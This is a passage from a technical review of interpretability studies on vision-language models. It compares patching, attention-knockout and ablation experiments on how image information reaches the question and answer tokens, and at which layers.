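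They patched only the last position, using a second run with different colours and a different direction in the question. This design distinguishes between two things the patched vector might contain, the finished answer and the location of the square in question. For example, the original picture might show red, green and blue squares from left to right, with a question about the left one, so the answer is "red". In the second run, the question is about the right-hand square, which is black. If the patch transfers the finished answer, the model should output "black". If it transfers only the location, the model should output "blue", the colour of the right-hand square in the original picture.

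In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, both happened at different depths:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the last position held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Red | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 20 to 22 | Blue | The position of the target square |
| 23 to 27 | Black | The colour itself |

The model therefore first identifies the relevant square and then retrieves its colour. The same three phases appeared in all five models the team studied, with both composite photographs and drawn pictures.

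A second experiment suggests that the model still uses the image tokens at this late stage. Cui and colleagues patched image tokens to swap the position information of the left and right squares without changing the colours. The model's answer switched to the opposite square even when they patched as late as layer 24. Patching only the squares didn't work reliably. They also had to patch the strip of background in line with each square, because the image encoder spreads position information across it.

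The "dual mechanisms" in the title are two sources of information about position, the image encoder and a backup in the language model, rather than the two routes to the answer. When the researchers removed the encoder's position information, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected by chance. The language model had rebuilt part of the order on the image tokens in layers 11 to 20.

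Cui and colleagues never patched the question tokens. Their results are consistent with the last token reading the colour directly from the image, but template tokens might also read some of it. Words in the question might supply the position, as the word "star" did for Gandikota and colleagues.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) also found that colour came from the image tokens. They showed nine models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and patched in vectors from a picture with the usual colour. Replacing the image tokens switched 51% to 84% of answers to the usual colour, while replacing the text tokens switched 0% to 2%.

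This result does not settle whether the colour takes the direct route, because the team patched only one layer per model. Replacing the vector at the last position at that layer changed at most 1% of answers, so the colour had not yet reached that position in a usable form. It could still have moved into the question tokens in a later layer and from there to the last position.

### Does the task explain the difference?

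Salazar and colleagues attribute the disagreement between these two teams to the task. They say Kang and colleagues asked about relations, while Cui and colleagues set a recognition task that happens to mention a relation. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments also differ in their images and prompts. Kang and colleagues mostly used photographs and named both answers in the prompt, while Cui and colleagues mostly used drawn pictures and an open prompt. Salazar and colleagues' own results show that each of these differences changes the route in some cases.

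The view that the route depends on the task is well supported for relations. Salazar and colleagues found the text-mediated route for drawn shapes with an open prompt, so it requires neither photographs nor listed answers. The evidence for colour questions is weaker. Nobody in these studies asked Cui and colleagues' question with a list of colours and then patched the question tokens, and the colour-word test by Kang and colleagues suggests that adding the list might change the route.

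The two findings are also partly compatible. Kang and colleagues derive their location vectors as roughly a linear transformation of position information in the image tokens, which attention copies into the object's name. Cui and colleagues show where that information comes from. An image encoder could supply the position information, and attention could then copy it into the object names.

Cui and colleagues tested relations on photographs from COCO-spatial by strengthening the position signal in all the image tokens before the first layer of the language model. With one fixed strength for all questions, this corrected 42.6% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The test can't identify the route, because a stronger signal at the input should help whether it reaches the last token position directly or through the question.

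### Fitting the earlier questions to the account

The same account can be applied to the questions on which the two earlier views are based. The table matches each type of question with the closest case in the patching experiments.

| Question | Earlier evidence | Closest patching case | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object, no options | Last position and template tokens read the image | Recognition, open prompt | Good |
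| Is the door right or left of the bed? | Question tokens read the image | Relations | Good |
| In which part of the image is the dog? | Question tokens read the image | Localization on photographs | Good |
| Is the door wood or metal? | Question tokens read the image | Recognition with listed answers; colour words | Plausible |
| Which is striated, bed or door? | Question tokens read the image | Recognition with listed answers | Plausible |
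| What do the bike and the dog have in common? | Question tokens read the image | None | Conjecture |
| Are there women or men running? | Question tokens read the image | None | Conjecture |
| Open questions that need outside knowledge | Question tokens read the image | None | Doubtful |
| Describe the image | Both routes contribute | None | Unknown |

The first three rows best support a reconciliation. The first is an especially close comparison, because Salazar and colleagues reused Neo and colleagues' questions and also found the direct pattern in LLaVA-1.5. The two "plausible" rows depend on extending a result about naming shapes and everyday objects to questions about an object's material or pattern.

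Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) partially checked three of these types in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They blurred pictures, darkened them or added noise until a model answered wrongly, then restored the clean image tokens at one layer to see whether the right answer returned. Their GQA questions were the three "Choose" types that Zhang and colleagues had used, which cover attributes, categories and relations. In seven models, restoration lost half its effect between 28% and 51% of the way through the layers.

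This is evidence against a late direct read for those questions. In open recognition, by contrast, Salazar and colleagues could change the answer through the image tokens at much greater depth. Bhutani and colleagues' result doesn't confirm the text-mediated route, though, because they treated everything after the image as one group, including the last position, which could have read the image directly in the earlier layers.

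The open knowledge questions are the hardest to fit to this account. They list no answers, and many presumably require the model to recognise something, so the account might predict that the last position reads the image directly. But Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the question tokens from attending to the image badly degraded these answers. The question tokens may only be locating the object for the last position to read, or they may need to combine what the image shows with remembered facts. No patching experiment supports either explanation.

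"Task" may also be too coarse a category. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Gandikota and colleagues, a single question involves two kinds of visual information: where to look and what is there. The evidence suggests that the model can settle the location first, with help from the question tokens, and then read the content from the image. A relations question asks for the location itself, so we would expect its answer to pass through the text. This one rule explains open recognition, relations and localization on photographs, but it fails for the lone shapes, whose position Qwen3-VL reads without the question tokens. It also needs an exception for listed answers, which can cause even an object's identity to pass through the text.

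## What a knockout result proves

Suppose a model answers "dog" when a user asks what is on the bed, and still answers "dog" when the last position can't attend to any image token. The last position may still read the dog from the image in a normal run, with the model getting the answer another way only when those edges are blocked. A large drop in performance is ambiguous too, because a block both removes information and disturbs the model, and either could cause the drop.

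Salazar and colleagues argue that knockout shows what a model can do without, which may differ from what it normally uses. In their object-naming experiments, for example, patching showed that the answer follows the image tokens and not the question tokens, yet blocking image→last in every layer did not lower accuracy.

### Need, sufficiency and use

Three claims about a route are easy to confuse, and each requires its own experiment:

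| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the route | Block it and leave the others open | The answer fails |
| The route is sufficient | Let only this route carry information about the picture | The answer is still right |
| The model uses the route in normal operation | Leave every edge open and change what the route carries | The answer changes to match |

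A route can be sufficient without being necessary. Bhutani and colleagues found this when they gave models degraded photographs and restored clean vectors at one layer, either for the image tokens or for all the text tokens after them. Each of the seven models had a band of layers where either restoration alone brought back at least about half of the recoverable answers. The band was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4. Within it, the model can often lose the information in one set of tokens and still answer from the other.

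Patching is the best of these tests of whether the model uses information, but it can miss small contributions. The restoration score compares probabilities, which barely change when one answer's logit is much higher than the others. Suppose the logit of "circle" is 10 higher than that of "star", and patching the question tokens reduces the difference to 8. The probability of "star" rises only from about 0.00005 to 0.0003, so the restoration score is practically zero even though the question tokens contributed. Salazar and colleagues write that recognition relies entirely on the direct route, but a score near zero doesn't rule out a small contribution from the question tokens.

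### Closing one route at a time

Salazar and colleagues blocked three kinds of edges in Qwen3-VL-4B, one kind at a time and in every layer. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Task | Images | Normal accuracy | No image | image→last | image→question | question→last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 100% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Shapes | 100% | 25.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
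| Localization | Shapes | 100% | 24.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 97.9% | 9.6% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Photographs | 85.1% | 26.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Photographs | 55.7% | 22.7% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking image→last does not lower accuracy much in any row, but the rows are averages, and accuracy on one dataset, Controlled CLEVR (scenes with two objects), fell by 9.6 points. The changes for recognition in photographs are too small to interpret, since 2.7 points is only four of 146 questions.

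Neo and colleagues had asked LLaVA-1.5 the same kind of questions about photographs, and blocking attention from the last position to just the object and its border eliminated a third of the correct answers. The two studies used different models and scored answers differently. Salazar and colleagues compared only the probabilities of 22 object names, so the correct name could still rank first after its probability fell.

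The image→question block hurt performance most on relations and on localization in photographs, the tasks where patching had shown that the answer follows the question tokens. The two methods therefore agree on which tasks depend most on the text. But with the block in place, the model still scored about 50% on relations in photographs, well above the 26.4% it scored without an image.

For relations between shapes, the contrast is greater. The answer followed the question tokens in 98% of the patched pairs, yet the model was still 89.5% accurate when those tokens couldn't attend to the image. Salazar and colleagues present the text-mediated route as a fallback for the direct one. Their figures suggest that the reverse also happens, with the last position or the template tokens getting from the image what the question tokens normally supply.

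When LLaVA-1.5-7B named shapes, patching showed the same direct pattern as in Qwen, but the knockout results were very different. Blocking image→question cut accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, exactly the model's score without the image, while blocking image→last lowered it by half a point. Judged by the knockouts alone, the task would seem text-mediated, even though patching indicates a direct path. The question tokens may have to attend to the image before the last position can retrieve the answer from it, as the word "star" did in the experiment by Gandikota and colleagues. Alternatively, the block may have damaged the model.

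### Answering from a picture of noise

To test whether the question tokens are sufficient, Salazar and colleagues ran the model on a real picture and saved the vectors at the question positions in every layer. They then ran it on random noise with the same question and inserted the saved vectors at those positions. The template tokens could pass information on, but they could get it only from the noise and the inserted vectors, so any information about the picture in the second run came through the question tokens.

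The test used only questions that the model normally answered correctly:

| Task | Images | Questions | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 400 | 100% |
| Relations | Shapes | 400 | 100% |
| Localization | Shapes | 400 | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 144 | 81.9% |
| Relations | Photographs | 1,361 | 94.9% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,897 | 95.8% |

The recognition results are the most surprising. With no usable image, the model could name most objects from the question tokens alone, even though it had almost always followed the image tokens when the two conflicted. Its score on photographs rose to 91.7% when a plain black or white picture replaced the noise, so the noise probably caused some of the failures.

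The 100% score for localizing shapes depends on counting only the four valid answers. The correct direction always ranked highest among them, so the question tokens did hold the position. Without that restriction, the model's first choice in 399 of 400 cases was "center", which was not a valid answer.

### The argument for a fallback

For recognition, the reasoning of Salazar and colleagues can be set out in four steps:

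1. In a normal run, the last position reads the object's identity from the image tokens.
2. The question tokens hold the same information.
3. The answer survives when the last position can't read the image.
4. The model must therefore switch to the question tokens when the direct route is closed.

The noise-image test supports step 2, and the knockout supports step 3. Step 1 is less certain because the patching didn't rule out the path image→template→last. If the answer normally takes that path, blocking image→last removes a path that matters little, and the model doesn't need to switch to another.

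Two earlier results make this a serious rival explanation. Kim and colleagues found that the template tokens and the colon could gather nearly all the image information LLaVA-1.5-7B used to name an object. In the letter task of Gandikota and colleagues, most answers survived when only the gaze heads were blocked, but hardly any survived when the path through the seven tokens just before the colon, mostly template tokens, was blocked too. The backup path ran through those tokens, and the earlier words of the question couldn't replace it.

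The template tokens may also explain why blocking question→last does so little. If the last position read the answer to a relations question from the question tokens, this block should greatly reduce accuracy, but accuracy on photographs fell by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that information could have passed through the unblocked template tokens or that the model could have gone back to the direct route, but they don't decide between the two.

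The causal mask keeps information about which two objects the user named out of the image tokens. So when the last position can't attend to the question in any layer, it can get that information only through the template tokens. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered almost as well as it did without the knockout, so the template tokens must at least have relayed the question. They may also have relayed the visual answer, or the last position may have used the relayed question to read the image directly.

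Template tokens matter more in some tasks than in others. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* tested template and question tokens separately in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using counting questions that the model answered immediately. Blocking the question tokens from reading the image lowered accuracy, but blocking the template tokens from reading it caused no observable loss.

A better test of the fallback would block image→last and image→template together, so that only the question tokens could attend to the image. If the model could still name the object, the answer would have to come through the question tokens. Salazar and colleagues report only the results of blocking these paths separately.

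*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* shows in another experiment how much a single block can miss. The model reasoned in writing about how many objects of one colour were in part of a picture. After 64 tokens, the researchers stopped all further tokens from reading the image. They did this once with question tokens that had read the image and once with question tokens that had not, replaying the same 64 tokens both times. Blocking the later tokens lowered the score by 6 points when the question tokens had read the image and by 14 when they had not. When the 64 tokens came from a run whose question tokens had never read the image, the drops were 16 and 36 points, respectively.

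### Self-repair in text-only models

Language models without vision also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

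Removing a layer that supported the answer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout can't explain this robustness.

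Weaker suppression by later layers can reduce the effect of a knockout. This resembles repair, even though no other component takes over the removed part's function. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that later components compensate for the removal of individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. This compensation was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another.

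Some of this is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing word scores, the model divides the final vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the number as a rough guide.

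Salazar and colleagues consider the rerouting in vision-language models a stronger form of the same phenomenon, since accuracy hardly falls. The comparison isn't quite fair, because McGrath and colleagues measured logits, which can change without affecting accuracy. For example, if the right answer's lead falls from 10 logits to 7, the model still gives that answer. We would need logits from both kinds of experiment to know how much stronger the compensation is.

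The mechanism may also differ from self-repair, in which later components change what they contribute after an earlier one is removed. The vectors in the noise-image test came from an undisturbed run, so the question tokens already held the object's identity before any intervention, and the last position only has to read this second copy. Knockout may make this easier by raising the attention weights on the tokens that remain visible.

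### When a drop is only damage

The same increase in weight can cause the opposite error, making a model fail even though the blocked edges carried nothing it needed. Fan and colleagues found such a case in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where deleting attention to the image hurt accuracy but moving that attention onto one random image token did not.

Knockout also creates situations that never occurred in training, such as question tokens that follow an image but can't attend to it. Rushing and Nanda warn that these interventions can cause internal states that no input could produce, and that the model may then behave erratically. InternVL2's repeated apologies in the experiment by Kaduri and colleagues are probably an example.

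The model's wrong answers can help distinguish missing information from general disruption. In the counting task, *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* replaced the keys and values at the image positions with those from a picture that had a different correct count. When the swap came before the model had written down the colours it needed, its answers shifted towards the other picture's count. General disruption would not push answers towards that particular number. After the model had written enough about the colours, the swap had no such effect.

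### Masking compared with mean ablation

Kim and colleagues used mean ablation for their head attribution, with averages from 100 photographs, because they expected masking to push the model into unfamiliar states. They describe masking as equivalent to setting the image's attention weights and values to zero, but masking also rescales the other attention weights.

The formula that splits a head's output into an image part and a text part shows the difference. Normally the output is $m\,\bar{v}_{\text{img}} + (1-m)\,\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$, where $m$ is the share of attention on the image. The two interventions change it to

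$$o_{\text{mask}} = \bar{v}_{\text{txt}}, \qquad o_{\text{mean}} = m'\,\bar{v}_{\text{avg}} + (1-m')\,\bar{v}_{\text{txt}}$$

Here $\bar{v}_{\text{avg}}$ is what the head extracts from the averaged image, and $m'$ is the attention the averaged image receives. If $m'$ is close to $m$, the text keeps roughly its normal share of attention, and the output loses only what distinguishes the original image from the averaged one.

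Mean ablation has its own problems. The model doesn't normally see an average of 100 photographs, and that average keeps whatever most photographs have in common. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that in a pilot on a small reasoning model, mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. The study used zero ablation instead, which removes a head's average output as well, and treated large effects only as evidence that the model needs those heads.

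Other replacements are meant to limit the damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts from the average and adjusts it to reduce the harm to the model's performance. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) keeps attention to the first and current tokens so that a text-only model still operates in a reasonably normal range.

No published work seems to compare masking and mean ablation directly on a vision-language model. The closest measurement is in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), which studied a model that controls a robot. The researchers removed the influence of the token that marks the start of the input, either by masking it or by setting its value vector to zero, which leaves the other attention weights unchanged. Masking changed the robot's final action less than zeroing the value vector did in all 15 starting situations.

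At the output of the attention step, masking caused the larger disturbance, 5.67 on average against 2.96. Later processing must have reduced its effect, rather than the other tokens making up for the missing one. A small change in the final output therefore doesn't show that an intervention caused little disturbance earlier in the model.

Letting the attention weights in later layers change after a knockout doesn't always affect the result much. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) removed heads from text-only models, once letting those weights change and once holding them at their original values, and the results were similar.

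For LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, the choice between masking and averages may matter a great deal. When Salazar and colleagues masked attention from the question to the image, the model could no longer name a single shape on a white background better than chance. Kim and colleagues also cut the whole question off from the image, but they used averages instead of masking, and 97.7% of their selected heads' score remained. The experiments used different pictures and measures, so the comparison doesn't prove that masking itself caused the 75.5-point drop. Running both interventions on the same pictures would show how much of the drop came from damage caused by masking.

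### When blocking improves the answer

Blocking attention sometimes raises accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-4B, hiding the image from the last position raised localization accuracy on photographs by 3.6 points. In InternVL3.5-4B, it raised accuracy on one collection of localization questions from 27.6% to 41.2%. Studies that include only questions the model answered correctly before blocking can't detect such gains.

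Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route can act as a noisy, competing signal. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) interprets gains from knockout in text-only models the same way. For localization, the block may instead change which answer words the model prefers. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 72.1% when the prompt listed the valid answers and 55.7% when it didn't, so many of its errors came from the answer format, not from a failure to see the object.

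In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) turned this effect into a method for improving answers. They first hid image tokens from all the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Performance stayed stable when they hid the 90% of image tokens that received the least attention. When they hid the 10% that received the most attention, the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, fell by more than half.

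They then tried nine masks of different sizes on each picture and counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly with any of them. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. This increase is only a potential gain, because the procedure gives the model nine attempts and needs the correct answer to choose among them.

The final method doesn't need the correct answer, and it doesn't simply hide the tokens that receive the least attention. It looks at how each token's attention is spread over the layers. Let $d_i^{\ell}$ be the largest attention weight that any text token gives image token $i$ in layer $\ell$. The method converts these weights into shares and computes their entropy:

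$$p_i^{\ell} = \frac{d_i^{\ell}}{\sum_k d_i^{k}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{\ell} p_i^{\ell} \log p_i^{\ell}$$

A token's entropy is low if it receives attention mainly in a few layers and high if it receives attention evenly throughout the network. The method hides high-entropy tokens first. To decide how many to hide, it tries nine proportions and picks the one that most changes how attention is spread over the image.

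Liu and colleagues compared this with hiding the same proportion of other tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Image tokens hidden from the text | V* | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| High entropy | 50.3% | 60.5% | 50.1% |
| Random | 40.3% | 55.7% | 45.6% |
| Low entropy | 38.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

V* tests small visual details and CountBench tests counting. Random masking brought no real gain, so the choice of tokens matters. Hiding the low-entropy tokens, which are supposed to be the important ones, was only slightly worse than hiding random ones. Entropy therefore seems more useful for identifying unneeded tokens than important ones.

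These gains show that edges to irrelevant parts of a picture can affect the answer in a normal run. They don't show whether the hidden tokens supplied misleading information or took attention away from useful tokens, because masking both removes the information and redistributes the attention. The method also can't distinguish the direct route from the text-mediated one, because it hides tokens from all text positions.

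### Tests that would show a route in use

Salazar and colleagues recommend combining patching between two pictures, knockout, and the noise-image test. To show that a model uses the direct route, the tests would also have to treat the template tokens as a separate group:

1. Take a second picture with a different answer and swap in only what the last position reads from the image tokens. The question and template tokens keep reading the first picture. If the model uses the direct route, its answer should change to match the second picture.
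2. Block image→last by itself, then together with image→question and image→template. A loss that appears only when several routes are closed means that one can replace another.
3. Let only the last position read the real picture, and give every other position an average one. The answer survives if the direct route is sufficient.
4. Repeat the blocks with averaged vectors, and with the same number of randomly chosen edges. This shows how much of any drop comes from the masking itself.

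Only the swap test establishes that the model uses the route. The other tests show whether the model could do the task without the route, whether the route is enough by itself, and whether a drop in performance can be trusted.

Gandikota and colleagues came closest to this standard when they asked a model which letter was inside a star. Changing the information that the gaze heads read at the last position, the colon, usually changed the answer to match, but blocking only those heads left most answers correct. The last position therefore used the direct route, although the model could usually have obtained the letter another way.

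## At which layers the transfer happens

Researchers also disagree about which layers transfer information from the image to the text tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that performance dropped most when they blocked attention in the first few layers. Kaduri and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered most, and Neo and colleagues found that blocking slightly deeper layers did the most damage.

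Four more studies are relevant here. *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) and *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention in LLaVA-1.5 while looking for ways to save computation by discarding image tokens. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about famous people and places. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (Gou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take video as input.

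The table puts the critical layers on relative depth, where 0% is the bottom of the network and 100% the top:

| Study | Model | Task | Edges blocked | Layers blocked at once | Critical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Short questions (GQA) | image→question | 9 | 0–10%, then about 25% |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Science and knowledge questions | image→question | 5 | 0–16% |
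| Huang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Short questions (GQA) | image→question | 8 | 0–25% |
| Huang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Locating an object | image→question | 8 | 25–100% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B | Describing an image | image→generated | All outside a band | 25–50% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Describing an image | image→generated | From a layer onward | 13–63% |
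| Kim, Kim and Han | LLaVA-NeXT-7B, tuned on video | Video questions | video→question | 9 | 19–63% |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Naming the main object | image→text | Random sets of heads | 44–63% |
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Naming a famous person or place | image→text | From a layer onward | 47–63% |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Naming an object | object→last | 10 | 47–75% |
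| Gou and colleagues | Four 7B video models | Video questions | video→text | From a layer onward | 50–60% |

These percentages are approximate, and some of them measure different things. Blocking the text's attention to the image in the first layers tests whether the model needs that attention there. Blocking it from a chosen layer to the top tests whether the transfer is complete by that layer. The 50–60% in the last row therefore marks the end of the transfer, which could have begun in the first layer.

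For Zhang and colleagues, the table lists the centre of each window, so the layers that matter may be up to four layers deeper than those listed.

The studies also examine different token positions. Question tokens could stop taking information from the image at 30% depth while the last position continues until 70%, so results for one are weak evidence about the other. Comparing models by relative depth also assumes that an 80-layer model distributes its computation across layers in the same proportions as a 32-layer model, which nobody has established.

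Researchers also use labels such as "early" inconsistently. Gou and colleagues conclude that models extract visual information in early layers, but accuracy in their tests rose most once text tokens could attend to video tokens at 50–60% of the model's depth, which other teams would call the middle layers.

### The dispute over the first layers

Some of the conflict remains after these adjustments. Zhang and colleagues cut the probability of the right answer by about 60% when they blocked the flow of information from the image to the question in windows centred on the first five layers. But Kim and colleagues found that heads in the early layers contributed little to naming an object.

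Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the question tokens first take in the general context of the scene. A model may need this context to compare a door with a bed but not to name the main object in a photograph, so both results could be correct.

The early drop is at least reproducible. Huang and colleagues blocked image→question in the first eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA fell from 61.9% to 39.4%. Blocking it in the next eight layers lowered accuracy only to 53.3%. They measured accuracy rather than probabilities and didn't first remove the questions the model got wrong, so neither that filter nor the use of probabilities can explain the drop.

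Damage from masking may also explain some of the 22.5-point drop that Huang and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues ran a control with one random image token on the same model and found that this damage accounted for the whole loss in the first two layers. Huang and colleagues blocked four times as many layers and didn't run this control.

Blocking these layers is unlikely to have caused general damage, though, because the model could still locate described objects almost as well with the same eight layers blocked, scoring 54.8%, compared with 58.3% before.

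A result on video is also evidence against general damage as the explanation. Kim, Kim and Han fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which has the same underlying language model as LLaVA-1.5-13B, on videos. They used the same nine-layer window as Zhang and colleagues and hid 1,152 video tokens from the question, twice the number of image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. The answer's probability fell by only 1.2% on average when the window was centred on the first five layers, but by 29.1% when it was centred on layers 11 to 15.

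This test used one type of question, about which of two opposite actions a video shows, but its result is still hard to reconcile with either explanation. Masking the early layers barely hurt the performance of a closely related model, so that model evidently did not depend on collecting general context there.

The task seems to matter more. Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to identify famous people and places, and hid the image from all text tokens from the first layer up to a chosen one. Accuracy declined gradually as more layers were blocked, then collapsed around the middle of the network, so the text tokens could get their first access to the image quite late and the model would still name most of the people and places. In one example, it recognised LeBron James with the image hidden up to layer 10, but described a man who appeared to be a basketball player when the image was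 hidden up to layer 19. The results varied between images, and for a picture of Donald Trump the model stopped giving the name once the block covered about five layers.

The choice of intervention may explain the remaining difference in results. Kim and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps what most photographs have in common, while masking removes that too. If question tokens in the first layers mainly need some ordinary image input, whatever it shows, then only masking would hurt performance. Fan and colleagues' control fits this explanation, since one random image token could supply such input. But the early drop would then have little to do with the scene in the picture, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues infer.

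### What gradients add

Yin and colleagues approached the problem without removing anything. For every attention edge, they estimated how much the model's error depends on it:

$$I_{ij}^{\ell} = \left|\sum_h A_{ij}^{h,\ell}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}^{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{ij}^{h,\ell}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. If the weight is 0.2 and the derivative is −3, removing the edge should raise the loss by about 0.6. The result is called a saliency score.

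They then added up the scores of all image→question edges in each layer and did the same for edges between image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image→question edges scored clearly higher in layers 1 to 3, while the edges between image tokens scored higher in layers 8 to 16. Yin and colleagues conclude that the image passes most of its information to the question in the shallow layers, and that the image tokens then consolidate what is left.

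Since every edge stays in place, disturbed attention weights can't explain this pattern. But the score has weaknesses of its own:

- It multiplies by the attention weight, which is high for the image in early layers even in heads that contribute little.
- It estimates the effect of a small change. If several edges carry the same information, each one can score close to zero although the model needs at least one of them.
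- It ignores the sign, so an edge that misleads the model scores as high as one that helps it.

The second weakness may also affect the study's finding that an image token has on average only 0.03% of the importance of an instruction token. An image contains many near-duplicate patches, so losing any one of them changes little.

Yin and colleagues also blocked attention from the question to the image. They set these weights to zero in the attention matrix itself, which leaves the weights on the text unchanged. Blocking in the first five layers changed many of the model's answers, but had much less effect in the last five. As a control, they blocked attention from randomly chosen tokens to the image, which made little difference.

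So the early layers matter even when the weights on the text don't grow. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' result for the first two layers. Either layers 3 to 5 transfer something the model needs, or the model needs the contribution that any image token would make, which zeroing removes but Fan and colleagues' control preserves. The test also compares only the early and late layers, not the middle layers where other teams found the transfer.

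In the 13-billion-parameter model, Yin and colleagues compared blocking image→question with blocking attention among the image tokens. The logarithm of the ratio of the second effect to the first was about −0.5 in shallow layers and nearly 1.2 in deep ones. If these are natural logarithms, blocking image→question did about 1.6 times as much harm in shallow layers, and blocking attention among the image tokens did about 3.3 times as much in deep ones.

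The deep-layer result is evidence against the transfer happening only in early layers. Image tokens can affect the answer only if some text position later attends to them. If attention among image tokens still matters deep in the network, text tokens must still be attending to the image in later layers.

Yin and colleagues built a pruning method on these findings, and its results are consistent with them. The method discards half of the 576 image tokens at layer 2 and three quarters of the rest at layer 8, leaving 72. Accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, was 78.6% with pruning and 78.3% without it. For short answers, the upper three quarters of the network therefore need few image tokens, but this result doesn't show that they need none. For captions and longer answers, Yin and colleagues delayed the second cut until layer 15 so that the model could extract more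 information from the image.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) offers a third kind of evidence by dividing the information behind a prediction into four parts: what only the image supplies, what only the text supplies, what both supply, and what only their combination supplies. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, the part unique to the image peaked in early layers on six types of GQA question and then declined steadily. The part unique to the text rose sharply in late layers. This fits an early transfer, but the method measures what the layers contain and doesn't identify the edges that carried the information.

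Swapping the image in the early layers could settle the dispute. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the question tokens would read a different photograph in layers 0 to 4 and the correct one from layer 5 on. If the answer shifted towards the other photograph, the early layers would be transferring content that affects the answer. If the answer did not change, the early drop would come from the blocking itself rather than from the loss of image content. Testing one replacement from a similar scene and one from a very different scene would show whether the question tokens pick up general context. The experiment would have to cover both GQA questions and object naming, and report both probability and accuracy, to separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

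### Answering a question and locating an object

Huang and colleagues asked why discarding image tokens does little harm to question answering but a lot to grounding, the task of locating an object from a description. One existing method, VisionZip, cuts LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens to an average of 64. With VisionZip, the model kept 89% of its GQA score but only 7% of its score on RefCOCO, which requires the model to return a box around the described object.

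They divided the 32 layers into four equal groups and blocked one group at a time. MMBench in the table is a broad test of perception and reasoning. All figures are scores in percent:

| Layers blocked | GQA, image→question | MMBench, image→question | RefCOCO, image→question | GQA, image→last | RefCOCO, image→last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| 0–7 | 39.4 | 51.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 57.9 |
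| 8–15 | 53.3 | 46.4 | 14.1 | 62.5 | 2.0 |
| 16–23 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 15.9 | 61.3 | 64.5 |
| 24–31 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 15.1 | 62.1 | 59.1 |

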